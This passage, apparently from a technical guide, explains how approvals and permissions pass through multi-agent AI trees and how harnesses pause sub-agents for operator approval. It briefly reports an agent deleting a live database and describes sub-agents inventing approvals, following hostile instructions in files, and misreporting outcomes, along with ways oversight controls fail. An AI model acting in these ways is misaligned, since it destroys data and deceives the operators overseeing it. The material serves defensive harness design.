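When one agent starts another, the builder has to decide what the new agent may do. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the drawbacks of two simple answers. Letting every agent inherit all the authority of the person who started the work gives most agents more power than they need, while limiting each agent to the permissions of its own account may leave the agents together unable to finish the job.

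An agent with more access than its task requires can do damage. In July 2025, the coding agent Replit Agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

A middle course gives each sub-agent only the permissions that its parent has and its own task needs:

permissions of the sub-agent = permissions of the parent ∩ needs of the task

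The symbol ∩ means "what both sets share". The lead agent in the database move may read, copy, delete, email and refund. Data needs only to read, copy and delete, Backup to read and copy, and Cleanup to read and delete. With these limits, Backup can't delete the database even if it misreads its task. Cleanup has permission to delete, but the gate at P2 still requires an answer for the specific deletion.

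*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other limits, such as a condition (only data held in the EU), a maximum number of levels through which authority can be passed down, or a requirement that several people agree. Narrowing permissions at each step is a common recommendation, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an idea shared by a few early sources and not yet a consensus.

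Agents should pass prohibitions down the tree in full, because a sub-agent can otherwise receive a task without the user's restrictions. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, tests whether those restrictions survive when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the operator tells the lead agent to keep the old database until Friday. If the lead agent leaves this out of its message to Data, Cleanup has no way to find out.

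The harness should enforce important prohibitions itself. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code's automatic check enforces a limit that the user states in conversation, but the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee. Deny rules also apply to sub-agents.

Claude Code's rule that no agent's message counts as the operator's approval is worth copying in any tree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises developers to recheck authority at each sensitive action, especially after a handoff or a delay. If Data tells Cleanup, "The operator has approved the deletion," the harness should look for the recorded answer to P2.

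### How Claude Code applies its rules to sub-agents

A Claude Code sub-agent normally inherits the permission mode of the main conversation. A developer can choose another mode for it, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores that choice if the main conversation is in auto mode, the mode that accepts file edits, or the mode that skips permission prompts.

A developer who gives Cleanup the Manual setting may therefore expect a prompt for each risky command and get none, because the main conversation is in auto mode. An ask rule protects P2 better. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves actions that match an ask rule. Ask rules match a command as written, though, so the developer should also remove any tools that Cleanup does not need.

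In auto mode, Claude Code checks a sub-agent's work at three points:

- Before the sub-agent starts, the automatic check reviews its task description and can block the start.
- While the sub-agent works, Claude Code applies the main conversation's rules to each action.
- When the sub-agent finishes, the check reviews its work and final report before the parent receives the report.

Anthropic explains that the check at the start is necessary because a sub-agent receives its parent's task message in place of a user message, so any instruction in that message appears to have the user's authority. If Data invents the instruction to delete the database, the check is most likely to catch this before Cleanup starts, while the instruction still appears as Data's own choice.

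The final review covers a different danger, which is that a sub-agent given a harmless task may read hostile instructions in a file or web page and follow them. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the sub-agent's report but still delivers it. The warning can stop Data from relying on a bad report, but it can't undo what the sub-agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

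Removing tool results also limits what the check can do. It may have a record that Backup ran a copy command, but not of whether the copy succeeded. A developer can pass that information to the check by attaching a note to the tool's result. Otherwise, another part of the system has to make sure the copy is complete before P2 goes ahead.

### What approval of a plan covers

People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, which is a reason to ask for approval of the plan at the start. Asking only then is risky because the agent's later actions may differ from the plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

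In Claude Code, approving a plan also changes the permission mode. The operator can choose to continue in auto mode or approve each edit by hand. If the operator started the session with the option to skip permissions, they can also choose at the plan prompt to turn off further prompts for the whole session. The chosen mode applies to whatever the agent does next, including steps that are not in the plan.

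A safer rule is that a plan approval covers a later action only if the plan named the action, its target and its limits, and if the operator already had every fact that the decision depended on. In the database move, this would work out as follows:

- P1 can be covered if the plan names the new provider and the records to copy.
- P2 still needs its own approval, because nobody can tell at the planning stage whether the copy will succeed.
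- P3 still needs its own approval too. The operator can agree to the wording in advance, but the email is true only after the deletion.
- P4 still needs approval unless the plan stated the recipient and the amount.

A good plan would therefore reduce four requests to three, or to two if it settled the refund. Devin, a coding agent in the survey by Wang and colleagues, also asks the user for approval both early and late, first for the plan and then for the finished code change.

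Approval to start a sub-agent should cover less than approval of a detailed plan. The operator can approve the sub-agent's task, tools and limits before it starts, but not an action whose details the sub-agent has yet to work out.

### How far a standing approval extends

Standing approvals save the most effort and can do the most damage, because each one removes future requests. Many Claude Code users grant very broad ones. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python code. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

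AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, rather than approving every future action of a given type. It also recommends excluding high-risk actions from standing approval or asking for them to be reconfirmed at set intervals, and recording every grant so that someone can revoke it.

Past approvals are a poor basis for new permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve the same request repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. A program that approved every Claude Code prompt would match users' decisions 97% of the time, so matching earlier answers is weak evidence of safety.

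According to Anthropic, a prohibition that a user states in a Claude Code conversation remains until the user lifts it, but permission given there for a blocked action normally covers that action once. The user also has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of a code project, is not enough unless the user names the branch. This is a sensible default for an agent tree, because applying a permission too broadly can destroy data, which is worse than the delay caused by applying a prohibition too broadly.

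In a tree, a standing approval also has to state which agents can use it. The operator might let Billing make refunds of up to $200 each and $1,000 in total, only to customers affected by the database move, and only until the move ends. The approval should not pass to Notices, or to any sub-agent that Billing starts, unless the operator includes them.

Revoking an agent's approval must also revoke the approvals its sub-agents received through it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a failure in which someone stops a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. If the operator stops Data, the harness should also stop Backup and Cleanup and cancel any standing approvals they received through Data.

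## Carrying a pause up the tree and the answer back down

When a rule requires the operator to approve an action, the harness must carry the request to the top of the tree and return the answer to the agent that asked. Most systems follow roughly the same steps, but they differ in how they pause and resume the agent, and each method requires a builder to guard against different mistakes.

### The procedure

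The harness needs one routine for the way up and another for the way down:

```
on_pause(agent, action):
    id   = a new request ID
    path = the agents from the lead agent down to this one
    save id, path, action and the agent's checkpoint
    mark the agent "waiting for operator"
    for each ancestor, starting with the parent:
        if the ancestor can keep working: leave the loop
        save its checkpoint and mark it "waiting for sub-agent"
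    show id, path and action to the operator

on_answer(id, decision):
    if id already has a decision: refuse this one and stop
    record the decision under id
    agent   = restore the agent that raised id
    outcome = continue the agent with the decision
    while outcome is a finished result and the agent has a parent:
        hand the outcome to the parent
        if the parent is busy or needs other results first: stop
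        agent   = the parent
        outcome = continue the parent
```

The harness saves the checkpoint before it shows the request. If it showed the request first, a crash before the save could leave the operator with a question that no agent is waiting on. It also records the decision before it resumes the agent, so a crash between those steps does not force the operator to decide again. The first two lines of `on_answer` have to be a single database operation, because otherwise two processes could both find the pause unanswered.

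If the agent reaches another gate, it pauses again with a new ID, and the first routine starts again. The harness can also delay showing a request. Just before the action runs, the harness should check that the approval still fits the current data.

The pause and the answer bypass the language models of the agents in between. If Data's model had to pass the operator's answer to Cleanup in a message, it could shorten or misstate the answer, and Cleanup could not tell a real approval from an invented one.

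### P2 on the way up and back

Suppose Backup has finished the copy and a program has confirmed that the copy is complete. Cleanup's model writes a tool call to delete the old database, and the harness stops the call at the gate. The harness saves Cleanup's conversation, including the unexecuted call, under the request ID P2 and the origin path "Lead agent, Data, Cleanup". Data cannot finish without Cleanup, and the lead agent cannot finish without Data, so the harness marks both as waiting.

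| Moment | Cleanup | Data | Lead agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cleanup reaches the gate | Waiting for the operator | Waiting for Cleanup | Waiting for Data |
| The operator approves P2 | Deletes the database | Waiting for Cleanup | Waiting for Data |
| Cleanup reports to Data | Finished | Working | Waiting for Data |
| Data reports to the lead agent | Finished | Finished | Working |

A rejection takes the same route. According to *Subagent approvals*, part of the documentation for Cubeo AI's service for running teams of agents, the sub-agent receives the rejection with any feedback and usually ends its turn by explaining that it did not act. The parent then continues with that explanation. The rejection does not count as a failure anywhere in the tree.

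Data therefore depends on Cleanup's wording. If Cleanup's report is vague, Data may tell the lead agent that the old database is gone. The harness can prevent this by attaching the recorded decision on P2 to the report.

### Replay in LangGraph

A LangGraph developer can pause a step anywhere in its code by calling `interrupt()`. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, this function raises an exception, the signal programs normally use to report an error. The exception travels up from the step through the calling code until LangGraph catches it, saves the state and returns the request to the application.

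An exception passes through many layers of code without extra work by the developer. But code that catches every error will also catch the pause, and LangChain warns against wrapping `interrupt()` in such code. The same danger probably applies higher up the tree. If Data's code catches every error from Cleanup so that it can retry after a network fault, P2 may never reach the lead agent.

To continue, the application sends the answer with the same thread ID, the label under which LangGraph stored the checkpoint. A new thread ID would start an empty run. LangGraph then reruns the step from its start (replay), and this time `interrupt()` returns the operator's answer instead of stopping.

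When a step calls another graph as a function and that graph pauses, LangGraph resumes by rerunning both the calling step and the step that paused. If the developer built the database move this way, answering P2 would rerun the lead agent's step that started Data, Data's step that started Cleanup, and the step in Cleanup that contains the gate.

Since version 1.2.12, a developer can also define the form of a valid answer, such as a yes-or-no decision with an optional note. If the developer defines it as a Python type, LangGraph rejects an answer that doesn't match, and the application can send a corrected one. If the developer supplies a JSON Schema instead, LangGraph passes it to the application but does not check the answer against it.

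### What replay costs

Suppose the old system consists of a database, a file store, a search index and a log archive, and Cleanup has to ask about each in turn. Each answer reruns one step at each of the three levels:

repeat runs = answers × levels = 4 × 3 = 12

With the three original runs, that makes 15 runs. The code before the pause in the lead agent and in Data runs five times. If Data's step emails the technical team that the cleanup is starting, and then starts Cleanup, the team gets five emails.

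Under replay, each pause causes more repeat runs in a deeper tree. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets sub-agents nest five deep by default, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. A tree of that depth has six levels including the lead agent, so four pauses at the bottom would cause 24 repeat runs. Parallel pauses can cause fewer, because the application can send their answers together and the agents above them then rerun only once.

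Any side effect before a pause must be safe to repeat. LangChain calls such an effect idempotent, meaning that repeating it does not change the result. Setting a record's status to "pending approval" is idempotent, but adding a line to a log is not. LangChain recommends placing side effects after the pause or in a separate step. In a tree, the developer has to follow this advice in every ancestor of the agent that pauses, too. Data, for example, has no gate of its own, but everything its step does before starting Cleanup comes before the pause.

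Putting several gates in one step is riskier still, because the approved actions between them can also run again. For example, a step might request approval for a $12,400 refund, pay it, and then ask whether to close the customer's account. When the operator answers the second question, the step starts over, reuses the stored approval, and pays the refund again. A step should therefore contain only one gate, with the approved action after it.

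LangChain also warns against asking questions in a loop within one step. The first answer replays one round of the loop, the second replays two, and so on. Four answers therefore replay 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds. The total grows with the square of the number of questions, although LangChain calls the growth exponential.

As a partial remedy, LangGraph lets a developer mark a function as a task, then stores the function's result and reuses it on replay. Khan explains this in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how five frameworks continue after an interruption.

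### Saving the whole run

OpenAI's kit for building agents, the Agents SDK, stops an agent before the tool starts, so no function is left half finished. The agent's state consists of its conversation, settings and the calls that have not run yet, and the program can write it all to a file.

OpenAI explains that the outermost run stops at the end of the turn and returns the pending approvals from every level of the tree. Once the application records the decisions, the kit continues at the waiting calls, including those in nested agents. The work before the gate should not need to run again, so four pauses in a row would not cause 12 repeat runs.

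Besides the question and answer, the saved state has to hold the application's context data, the decisions so far, and the input and unfinished work of nested agents. OpenAI omits the keys for its tracing service by default and advises developers not to put other secrets in the context data. Because the saved state also contains approvals, builders should restrict who can change it.

Standing approvals are part of the saved state too, so they still apply when the application continues the same run after a restart. Strands Agents, however, leaves some answers out of its saved state once they have been used because, according to a code comment, keeping them would give the restored agent a standing approval.

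Cubeo AI's *How tool approval works* describes how Cubeo records every tool call and every agent's turn as a task in a tree. A task that needs the operator gets the status `waiting_for_human`, and each task above it gets `waiting_for_children`. After approval, the tool runs, its agent finishes, and the statuses change back one level at a time. An operator who finds a parent stuck in `waiting_for_children` can look below it for the task that needs an answer. The chat and the dashboard display the same task record, so a leftover approval button like those in Cursor is less likely.

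The statuses also reveal whether a tool had started before it paused:

- A tool that needs approval goes from `pending` to `waiting_for_human` and starts only after the operator approves it.
- A tool that asks a question partway through goes from `pending` to `in_progress` and then to `waiting_for_human`, so it may already have changed something.

Strands Agents combines saved state with a small amount of replay. Strands Agents' *Interrupts* describes pauses raised by a tool or by a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call. When the answer arrives, Strands reruns only the tool or hook that paused. It keeps the results of finished tools and does not call the model again, which saves money and ensures that the operator's answer applies to the call the model originally wrote. In a graph or swarm, Strands sends each answer to the agent that raised the matching pause.

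### Matching answers to pauses

LangGraph's matching by position fails when parallel tools reach their gates in a different order on replay, as with the circle and the square. Ordinary code can cause the same failure by skipping a question that no longer applies.

Suppose one step in Cleanup asks whether to delete the log archive, if there is one, and then whether to delete the old database. The operator approves the first deletion, the step deletes the archive, and the operator then rejects the second deletion. When LangGraph replays the step after the rejection, the archive no longer exists, so the code skips the first question.

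| Position | Stored answer | Question on the last run |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Approve (meant for the archive) | Delete the old database? |
| 2 | Reject (meant for the database) | None |

The database question now comes first and takes the first answer, so Cleanup deletes the database that the operator refused to delete.

If the harness stores each answer under a request ID, skipping the archive question doesn't affect the database question. But the ID must stay the same on every run, because a random ID generated anew on each replay would never match the stored answer. Several parallel calls can share an ID if it is based only on the location of the pause, which caused LangGraph's duplicate IDs.

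The ID that comes with each tool call is a better way to identify a pause than numbering the pauses in order. The ID stays the same as long as the harness saves the model's output and does not have the model generate the call again. Numbering would also separate parallel calls, but the numbers could change if the tools reached their gates in a different order.

Eino, an agent framework for the Go programming language, builds the request ID from the origin path. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* calls this ID an address and says that it stays the same from one run to the next. The address of P2 might look like this:

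`agent:Lead;agent:Data;agent:Cleanup;tool:delete_database:1`

The number at the end distinguishes this call from others to the same tool. The application receives a flat list of pauses and answers them by ID. Each pause also links to its parent, so the application can show the operator the whole chain. By contrast, OpenAI's pending request identifies only the agent that asked, and Cubeo's approval card shows the tool and its input. Builders using either may have to add the chain themselves.

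A developer who writes a custom parent agent in Eino has to catch each sub-agent's pause and wrap it, along with the parent's own state, in a combined pause. Tools that use Eino's older pause function also need wrapping. Otherwise, their pauses have no proper address, so the application cannot send an answer to a specific one.

LangGraph matches answers to parallel branches by ID, but it matches decisions on several calls from one agent by order. A decision given out of order can therefore reach the right agent but apply to the wrong call. LangChain's sample code for streaming reads only the first pause in the list, so a builder who copies it for an agent tree has to add a loop over the rest.

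### Questions from a tool on another server

Sometimes the question comes from a tool on someone else's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) is an open standard for connecting agents to such tools. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) reports that before July 2026, MCP servers commonly kept a connection open and held the half-finished call in memory while a person decided. The answer had to reach the same server process, so a restart or a dropped connection could end the call.

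The version of July 28, 2026 ends the request instead. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange:

1. The agent's harness calls the tool.
2. The server ends the request with the result type `input_required`. It includes its questions, each under its own key, and usually a piece of text called `requestState`, which records where it stopped.
3. The harness puts the questions to the operator.
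4. The harness repeats the original call, adding the answers under the same keys and returning `requestState` unchanged.
5. The server checks both and completes the action, or asks again.

Any copy of the server can handle the second call, because the call includes everything the server needs. Supabase, a database company whose MCP server keeps no sessions, says the new method lets its tools ask before running a query that would delete data. As with replay, the server starts the call again from the beginning, so it repeats any earlier work unless it recorded its progress in `requestState`.

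Because `requestState` passes through the client, someone could alter it. The standard requires servers to protect it, for example with a digital signature, if a change could affect permissions or the action. The standard also recommends tying `requestState` to one user and one request, and making it expire after a short time. Someone could still submit it twice before it expires, so a server that must pay a refund only once needs its own record of used approvals.

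Caldeira built a demonstration in which a LangGraph agent asks to run a database change that drops a table of users. The signed state expires after five minutes. An operator who takes longer would have to answer a new question, so a real system may need a longer limit. The design should let a second server finish the call, but the demonstration has only one server and does not show this. Caldeira also keeps the agent's checkpoint separate from `requestState`, because the checkpoint lets the agent continue after a restart, while `requestState` lets the server verify the call.

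MCP covers only the link between the harness and the tool's server. The harness is not allowed to interpret `requestState`, and the July version of MCP removed an ID from questions that send the user to a web page. If Cleanup calls an MCP tool and the tool returns a question, the harness has to add its own request ID and origin path before passing the question up the tree.

### When the operator answers only some requests

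Systems disagree about what should happen when several requests are pending and the operator answers only some. TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, waits for all of them. In TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, the application keeps each answer as a draft until every pending request has one. The server then accepts the whole set or none of it, according to TanStack's *Multiple Interrupts*. Other systems accept partial answers in different ways:

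| System | What happens to the unanswered requests |
| :- | :- |
| OpenAI | The run pauses again for them, after the answered calls have gone ahead |
| CloudWeGo (Eino) | Each unanswered component has to pause again and pass its saved state on |
| Strands Agents | The program clears them, and the tools presumably raise them again when they rerun |
| Cubeo AI | They stay on separate cards, and the team resumes only when the operator has resolved all those in the same turn |
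| Model Context Protocol | The server asks again for any answer it needs |

The all-or-nothing rule prevents the system from applying only some of a set of answers, which is useful when the actions belong together. It works badly for the database move because, if P1 and P2 are pending at the same time, the operator has to decide on the deletion before the copy can start. Rejecting P2 would let P1 proceed, but Cleanup would normally take the rejection as an instruction not to try again. An agent tree with steps that depend on each other therefore needs to accept partial answers.

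Eino leaves part of this work to the developer. A custom component that receives no answer must pause itself again. Otherwise, it could lose its state or continue without approval. Eino also marks every component above an answered pause as a target of the answer, so a parent with its own question must check whether it received data before treating that question as answered.

### Duplicate answers and crashes

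The same answer may arrive twice if an operator clicks twice or an application resends it after a slow response. Khan tested what happens when several processes continue from the same stored pause at once. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process ran the approved action, and the share never fell below 93.3%. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all 10 trials. If this happened with P4, the two processes would pay out $24,800 instead of $12,400.

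Answers that arrived one after the other did not cause this problem. It can occur at any time while the approved step is running, so slow actions are more exposed. Khan's remedy is the first check in `on_answer`, which requires a process to claim the pause in shared storage before it runs anything. With this check, only one process went ahead in each of 10 trials, and any others were refused.

Changing an answer can also fail. In all five LangGraph releases that Khan tested, up to 1.2.9, an application could return to a stored pause and give a different answer, but LangGraph kept using the first. An operator who wants to take back an approval should therefore stop the run instead of relying on a second answer.

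A crash differs from an ordinary pause because the program may stop between carrying out an action and recording that it did so. Khan found that frameworks handle crashes and restored checkpoints differently:

| Framework | What happened to earlier work |
| :- | :- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It reused completed tasks after a pause but repeated recorded work after a forced shutdown |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It repeated completed actions, although its documentation promises that it will not |
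| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | It repeated the work before a wait, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It could not continue after a crash in the middle of a step |

A builder can add protection for payments outside the framework, since many payment services accept a unique key with each payment and ignore a second payment with the same key. The harness should derive this key from the request ID rather than let the model choose it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a restore, a model may write a slightly different request, which a duplicate check then misses.

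### Long waits, restarts and new code

An operator may take days to answer, and if the program waiting for the answer restarts in that time, a checkpoint held only in its memory is lost. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) recommends storing checkpoints in a database such as SQLite or Postgres for real use. It adds that if the approval happens outside the application and no agent has to continue from it, an ordinary queue is probably simpler.

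Shared storage also lets another machine continue the run. Eino can do this if both machines use the same checkpoint ID and a common store such as Redis. However, Eino's lower-level tools for building graphs do not save the explanation that accompanies a pause, so the application has to store that text if the operator might read the request after a restart.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Its sample code for an expense claim sets a seven-day limit, after which silence counts as a failure and the payment is not made. Cubeo never lets a request expire and advises operators to clear old ones by hand. If a builder sets a limit, the harness should deliver an expired request to the sub-agent as a refusal. Otherwise the agents above it could keep waiting for an answer that the operator can no longer give.

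Developers may also change the agents during the wait. A new version might rename a tool, rewrite an instruction or use a different model, and the old checkpoint may not work with it. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each saved run and resuming it with the matching code. For JavaScript, this can mean installing two versions of the kit side by side.

Matching answers to questions by position makes code updates more dangerous. Suppose a step asks for approval to delete the log archive and then the database. The operator approves the first deletion, and while the second question is pending, a developer removes the archive question from the code. When the operator rejects the database deletion, the replayed step uses the old archive approval as the answer to the database question. Builders who use LangGraph can avoid this by finishing or canceling pending runs before they remove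 or reorder questions in a step.

### Choosing between replay and saved state

The choice depends mostly on where the agent has to stop. Replay lets a developer put a question in the middle of ordinary code without the program having to save every local variable at that point. It also suits short steps that only read data, because rerunning them takes little work. But the developer has to make the code before each pause safe to repeat, at every level of the tree, and keep the questions in a fixed order.

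Saving the agent's state avoids most of the repeated work and suits approval gates placed directly before a tool call. It needs more storage, and the stored data may include private information. The harness also has to define where an agent can stop, because a running function is much harder to save than a conversation and a list of waiting calls.

Cloudflare's Code Mode uses a log to reduce repeated work during replay. The model writes a short program that calls tools. After an approval, Cloudflare reruns the program but takes the results of completed calls from the log, so only the approved call and the code after it do anything new. Because Cloudflare reruns the stored source code, an update to the agent during the wait should not change the order of the calls. The log prevents repetition only for effects that go through logged calls.

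Saved state fits the database move better because all four gates come directly before a tool call and the tree has three levels. If the company later adds a tool that has to pause for an answer halfway through its work, the builder can use replay for that tool, with a log of its completed calls, and keep saved state for the agents above it.

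## When to interrupt the operator, and who waits meanwhile

Once the harness can carry a pause to the operator, the builder still has to decide which agents stop while a request is pending and when the operator sees it. The two choices are linked, because a two-minute delay holds up much less work if the other agents keep running than if the whole tree stops.

### What stops during a pause

A pause can stop the whole tree, only the branch that raised it, or every branch that depends on the answer.

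A pause in one branch can stop the whole tree in LangGraph, which runs a graph in rounds called supersteps. All the steps that are ready run in parallel, and the next round begins when they have finished. In the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how a chemistry agent could keep calculating while some of its jobs waited in a queue on another computer. Another user tested this on version 1.2.9 with one paused branch and an unrelated two-step branch. The unrelated branch finished its first step, which was in the same round as the pause, but its second step ran only after the pause ended.

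With three paused jobs, LangGraph accepted each answer as it came but ran the follow-up work only after receiving the last answer. Its list of pending requests still showed all three after the user had answered one, so an application should keep its own record of which requests the operator has answered.

The first request can also reach the operator late. Louis, in *Best Pattern for “Batch” Human Review with Multiple LangGraph Workers?*, reports a test in which an agent started several parallel tasks with a limit on how many could run at once. LangGraph ran all the tasks before it showed any of their pauses, so the framework determined when requests reached the operator. If a lead agent ran ten three-minute tasks this way, two at a time, a request from the first pair would be ready within three minutes but would reach the operator after 15.

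Other systems stop only the branch, as Claude Code does with background sub-agents. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-agent system in which one approval component serves every session, so several agents can wait at once without coordinating with each other. That suits unrelated jobs, but in the database move Notices depends on a deletion in another branch. While P2 is pending, the Data branch stops under any of the three rules, and the rest of the tree behaves like this:

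| What stops | Billing | Notices | What the harness needs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The whole tree | Stands still | Stands still | One saved state |
| Only the branch that asked | Keeps working | Keeps working, and may ask to send the email too early | A saved state for each branch |
| Every branch that depends on P2 | Keeps working | Drafts the email, then waits | A record of which action depends on which |

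The last rule fits the database move best, but the developer has to specify the dependencies correctly. In MSJavaScript's thread, the user who ran the tests also tried a step that followed two branches of different lengths. LangGraph ran the step twice, once after each branch finished. If the developer connected Notices' sending step to both the draft and the deletion in this way, P3 would come up as soon as the draft was ready, and again after the deletion.

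The developer can prevent this by declaring that the step needs both branches. LangGraph also has a `defer` setting, which holds a step until nothing else is pending. The user preferred `defer`, because a step that needs both branches never runs if the agent skips one. In the database move, though, `defer` would also make the email wait for Billing's refund.

To let unrelated branches continue, a LangGraph developer has to put them in separate runs and have a coordinator start each run when its dependencies are complete. For the database move, one run for Billing and another for Data and Notices would be enough.

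### Four ways to interrupt a person

The operator usually has other work, and the best evidence on how to interrupt it predates AI agents. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, had 36 people play a video game with repeated interruptions from a second task. Players moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, and had to bounce each jumper three times, in three different places. The second task, matching shapes by form or color, covered the game while it kept running.

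Each trial lasted four and a half minutes, with 59 jumpers and 80 matches. Every participant did 12 practice trials and then 12 that counted, which covered all four methods of interruption and each task on its own. McFarlane varied the order between groups so that practice would not favor one method.

| Method | When the matches appeared | Best at | Worst at |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Immediate | As soon as they arrived | Prompt matches | Switches between tasks, accuracy of matches |
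| Negotiated | A brief flash announced them, and the player chose when to start | Saving jumpers | Prompt and complete matches, level with scheduled |
| Mediated | When few jumpers were on the screen, or the queue grew too long | Complete matches, level with immediate | Predictability, level with immediate |
| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches | Saving jumpers |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, except where small differences in promptness are critical. Players made more wrong matches under immediate interruption than under any other method, but as a share of the matches they attempted, the only clear difference was between immediate and scheduled interruption.

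In an approval system, asking the operator at once is immediate interruption. Holding requests in a queue that the operator opens at will is negotiated interruption, and having a program pick a quiet moment is mediated interruption. Collecting requests for a short window resembles scheduled interruption because it holds them back, although the window begins when the first request arrives. Waiting until every agent has finished or paused has no real counterpart in the experiment, because the timing depends on the agents, not the operator.

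The comparison is limited because a match takes seconds, while an operator may need a minute or more to read a request. McFarlane also warns that the tasks were independent and that the results might differ for dependent tasks, like those in the database move.

Still, the study supports a quiet notice as the default, with immediate interruption for urgent requests. Letting the operator choose when to respond has a drawback, since players who could put matches off left more of them undone. Seventeen participants ranked negotiation first, but nine ranked it third or last, so the timing should be a setting the operator can change.

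McFarlane observed informally that some players could not leave the matching task until no matches were left, because each finished match brought the next one into view. An approval screen that opens the next request automatically may keep an operator answering requests in the same way, and people who answer many prompts in a row catch fewer dangerous ones.

### What batching saves and costs

Suppose the four requests in the database move arrive at 0:00 (P1), 0:40 (P4), 1:30 (P3) and 6:00 (P2). Also suppose for now that Cleanup requests its deletion without waiting for the copy, and that the operator answers every request as soon as they see it.

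| Rule | The operator sees requests at | Interruptions | Added delay for P1, P4, P3, P2 (seconds) | Mean delay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ask at once | 0:00, 0:40, 1:30, 6:00 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 seconds |
| Two-minute window, opened by the first waiting request | 2:00, 8:00 | 2 | 120, 80, 30, 120 | 87.5 seconds |
| Wait until every branch has finished or paused | 6:00 | 1 | 360, 320, 270, 0 | 237.5 seconds |

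The window saves two interruptions but adds 350 seconds of waiting in total, or 175 seconds per interruption saved. Waiting for every branch saves one more interruption but adds another 600 seconds. It also makes every request wait for the slowest agent, so if Cleanup took an hour to reach its gate, P1 would wait an hour as well.

If the operator chooses when to check the queue and does so at 5:00 and 10:00, no request interrupts them, but requests wait an average of 252.5 seconds. The wait depends on when the operator checks, which is a reason to combine this rule with a time limit.

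The window should have a fixed end. If each new request restarted the two minutes, the operator would see the first three requests at 3:30, and the mean delay would rise to 155 seconds without reducing the number of interruptions. With a steady stream of requests, the window might never close. In the example, P2 waits two minutes and no other request arrives. The harness can avoid some waits like this by ending the window early when no other agent is able to raise a request.

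Batching should not override the order of the work. With the two-minute window, the operator gets P3 at 2:00, before any agent has copied or deleted anything. The harness therefore has to hold P2 and P3 until the steps before them are complete. P4 can still share a window with P1.

The operator is then interrupted three times: for P1 and P4 together, then for P2, then for P3. A longer window cannot reduce that number, because P2 needs the result of P1 and P3 needs the result of P2. In any agent tree, the minimum number of interruptions is the length of the longest chain in which each approval depends on the one before, unless the operator has already approved some of them as part of the plan.

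### Urgent requests and the order of the queue

*Calm Agent* (2026), a proposal for agents that demand less of people's attention, points out that grouping requests can delay urgent decisions. It suggests keeping questions that can wait available but unobtrusive, and giving time-sensitive ones a stronger signal.

An urgent request should therefore skip the window. Suppose the refund in P4 must go out before a bank's cutoff one minute later. The harness shows P4 at 0:40 and adds P1, since it is interrupting the operator anyway. P3 then opens a new window that closes at 3:30, and the operator sees P2 at 8:00. The operator is interrupted three times instead of twice, but the mean delay falls to 70 seconds.

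The harness should decide which requests are urgent from facts such as a deadline or the harm caused by each minute of delay. If agents could mark their own requests as urgent, every agent with an unfinished task would have a reason to do so.

When several requests are waiting, the system must choose which one the operator sees first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only part of the time. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. The paper proves that no score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. In one example, adding a third task reverses the best order of the other two, because an agent that may find its own answer should leave the person free for an agent that can't.

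Approvals are simpler because an agent can't find the operator's consent in old records. In the model, when only the person can resolve the remaining questions and the agents have no other work, the best rule is to start with the task whose delay would do the most harm. The model treats tasks as independent. In a tree, the harm from delaying a request should also include the delay to work that depends on it. P1 therefore comes before P4, because P1 holds up the deletion and the email, while P4 holds up only Billing.

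Careful scheduling helps mainly when the operator is hard to reach. Wang, Liu and Wang tested their policy with language-model agents on purchasing tasks and compared it with a policy that ignored how agents delay one another. When the person was rarely available and search costs were high, their policy cost 11.2% less on average, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available and search costs were high, the two policies cost the same.

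Under the model, it is also better for an agent to ask early when it has other work to do while it waits. Backup could request P1 as soon as it has settled the provider and the scope of the copy, then keep listing the records while the operator decides. Most approval gates don't allow this, because they stop the agent at the tool call.

Capping the number of questions is another way to protect the operator's time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to between one and three questions per task in tests with simulated customers. The limits cut the estimated demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of their task scores. Once an agent had used up its questions, it carried on without asking. That is acceptable for a question about preferences but not for an approval gate, and the study exempted confirmations that the task's rules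 required. A builder can cap preference questions to leave more of the operator's time for approvals.

### How many agents one operator can serve

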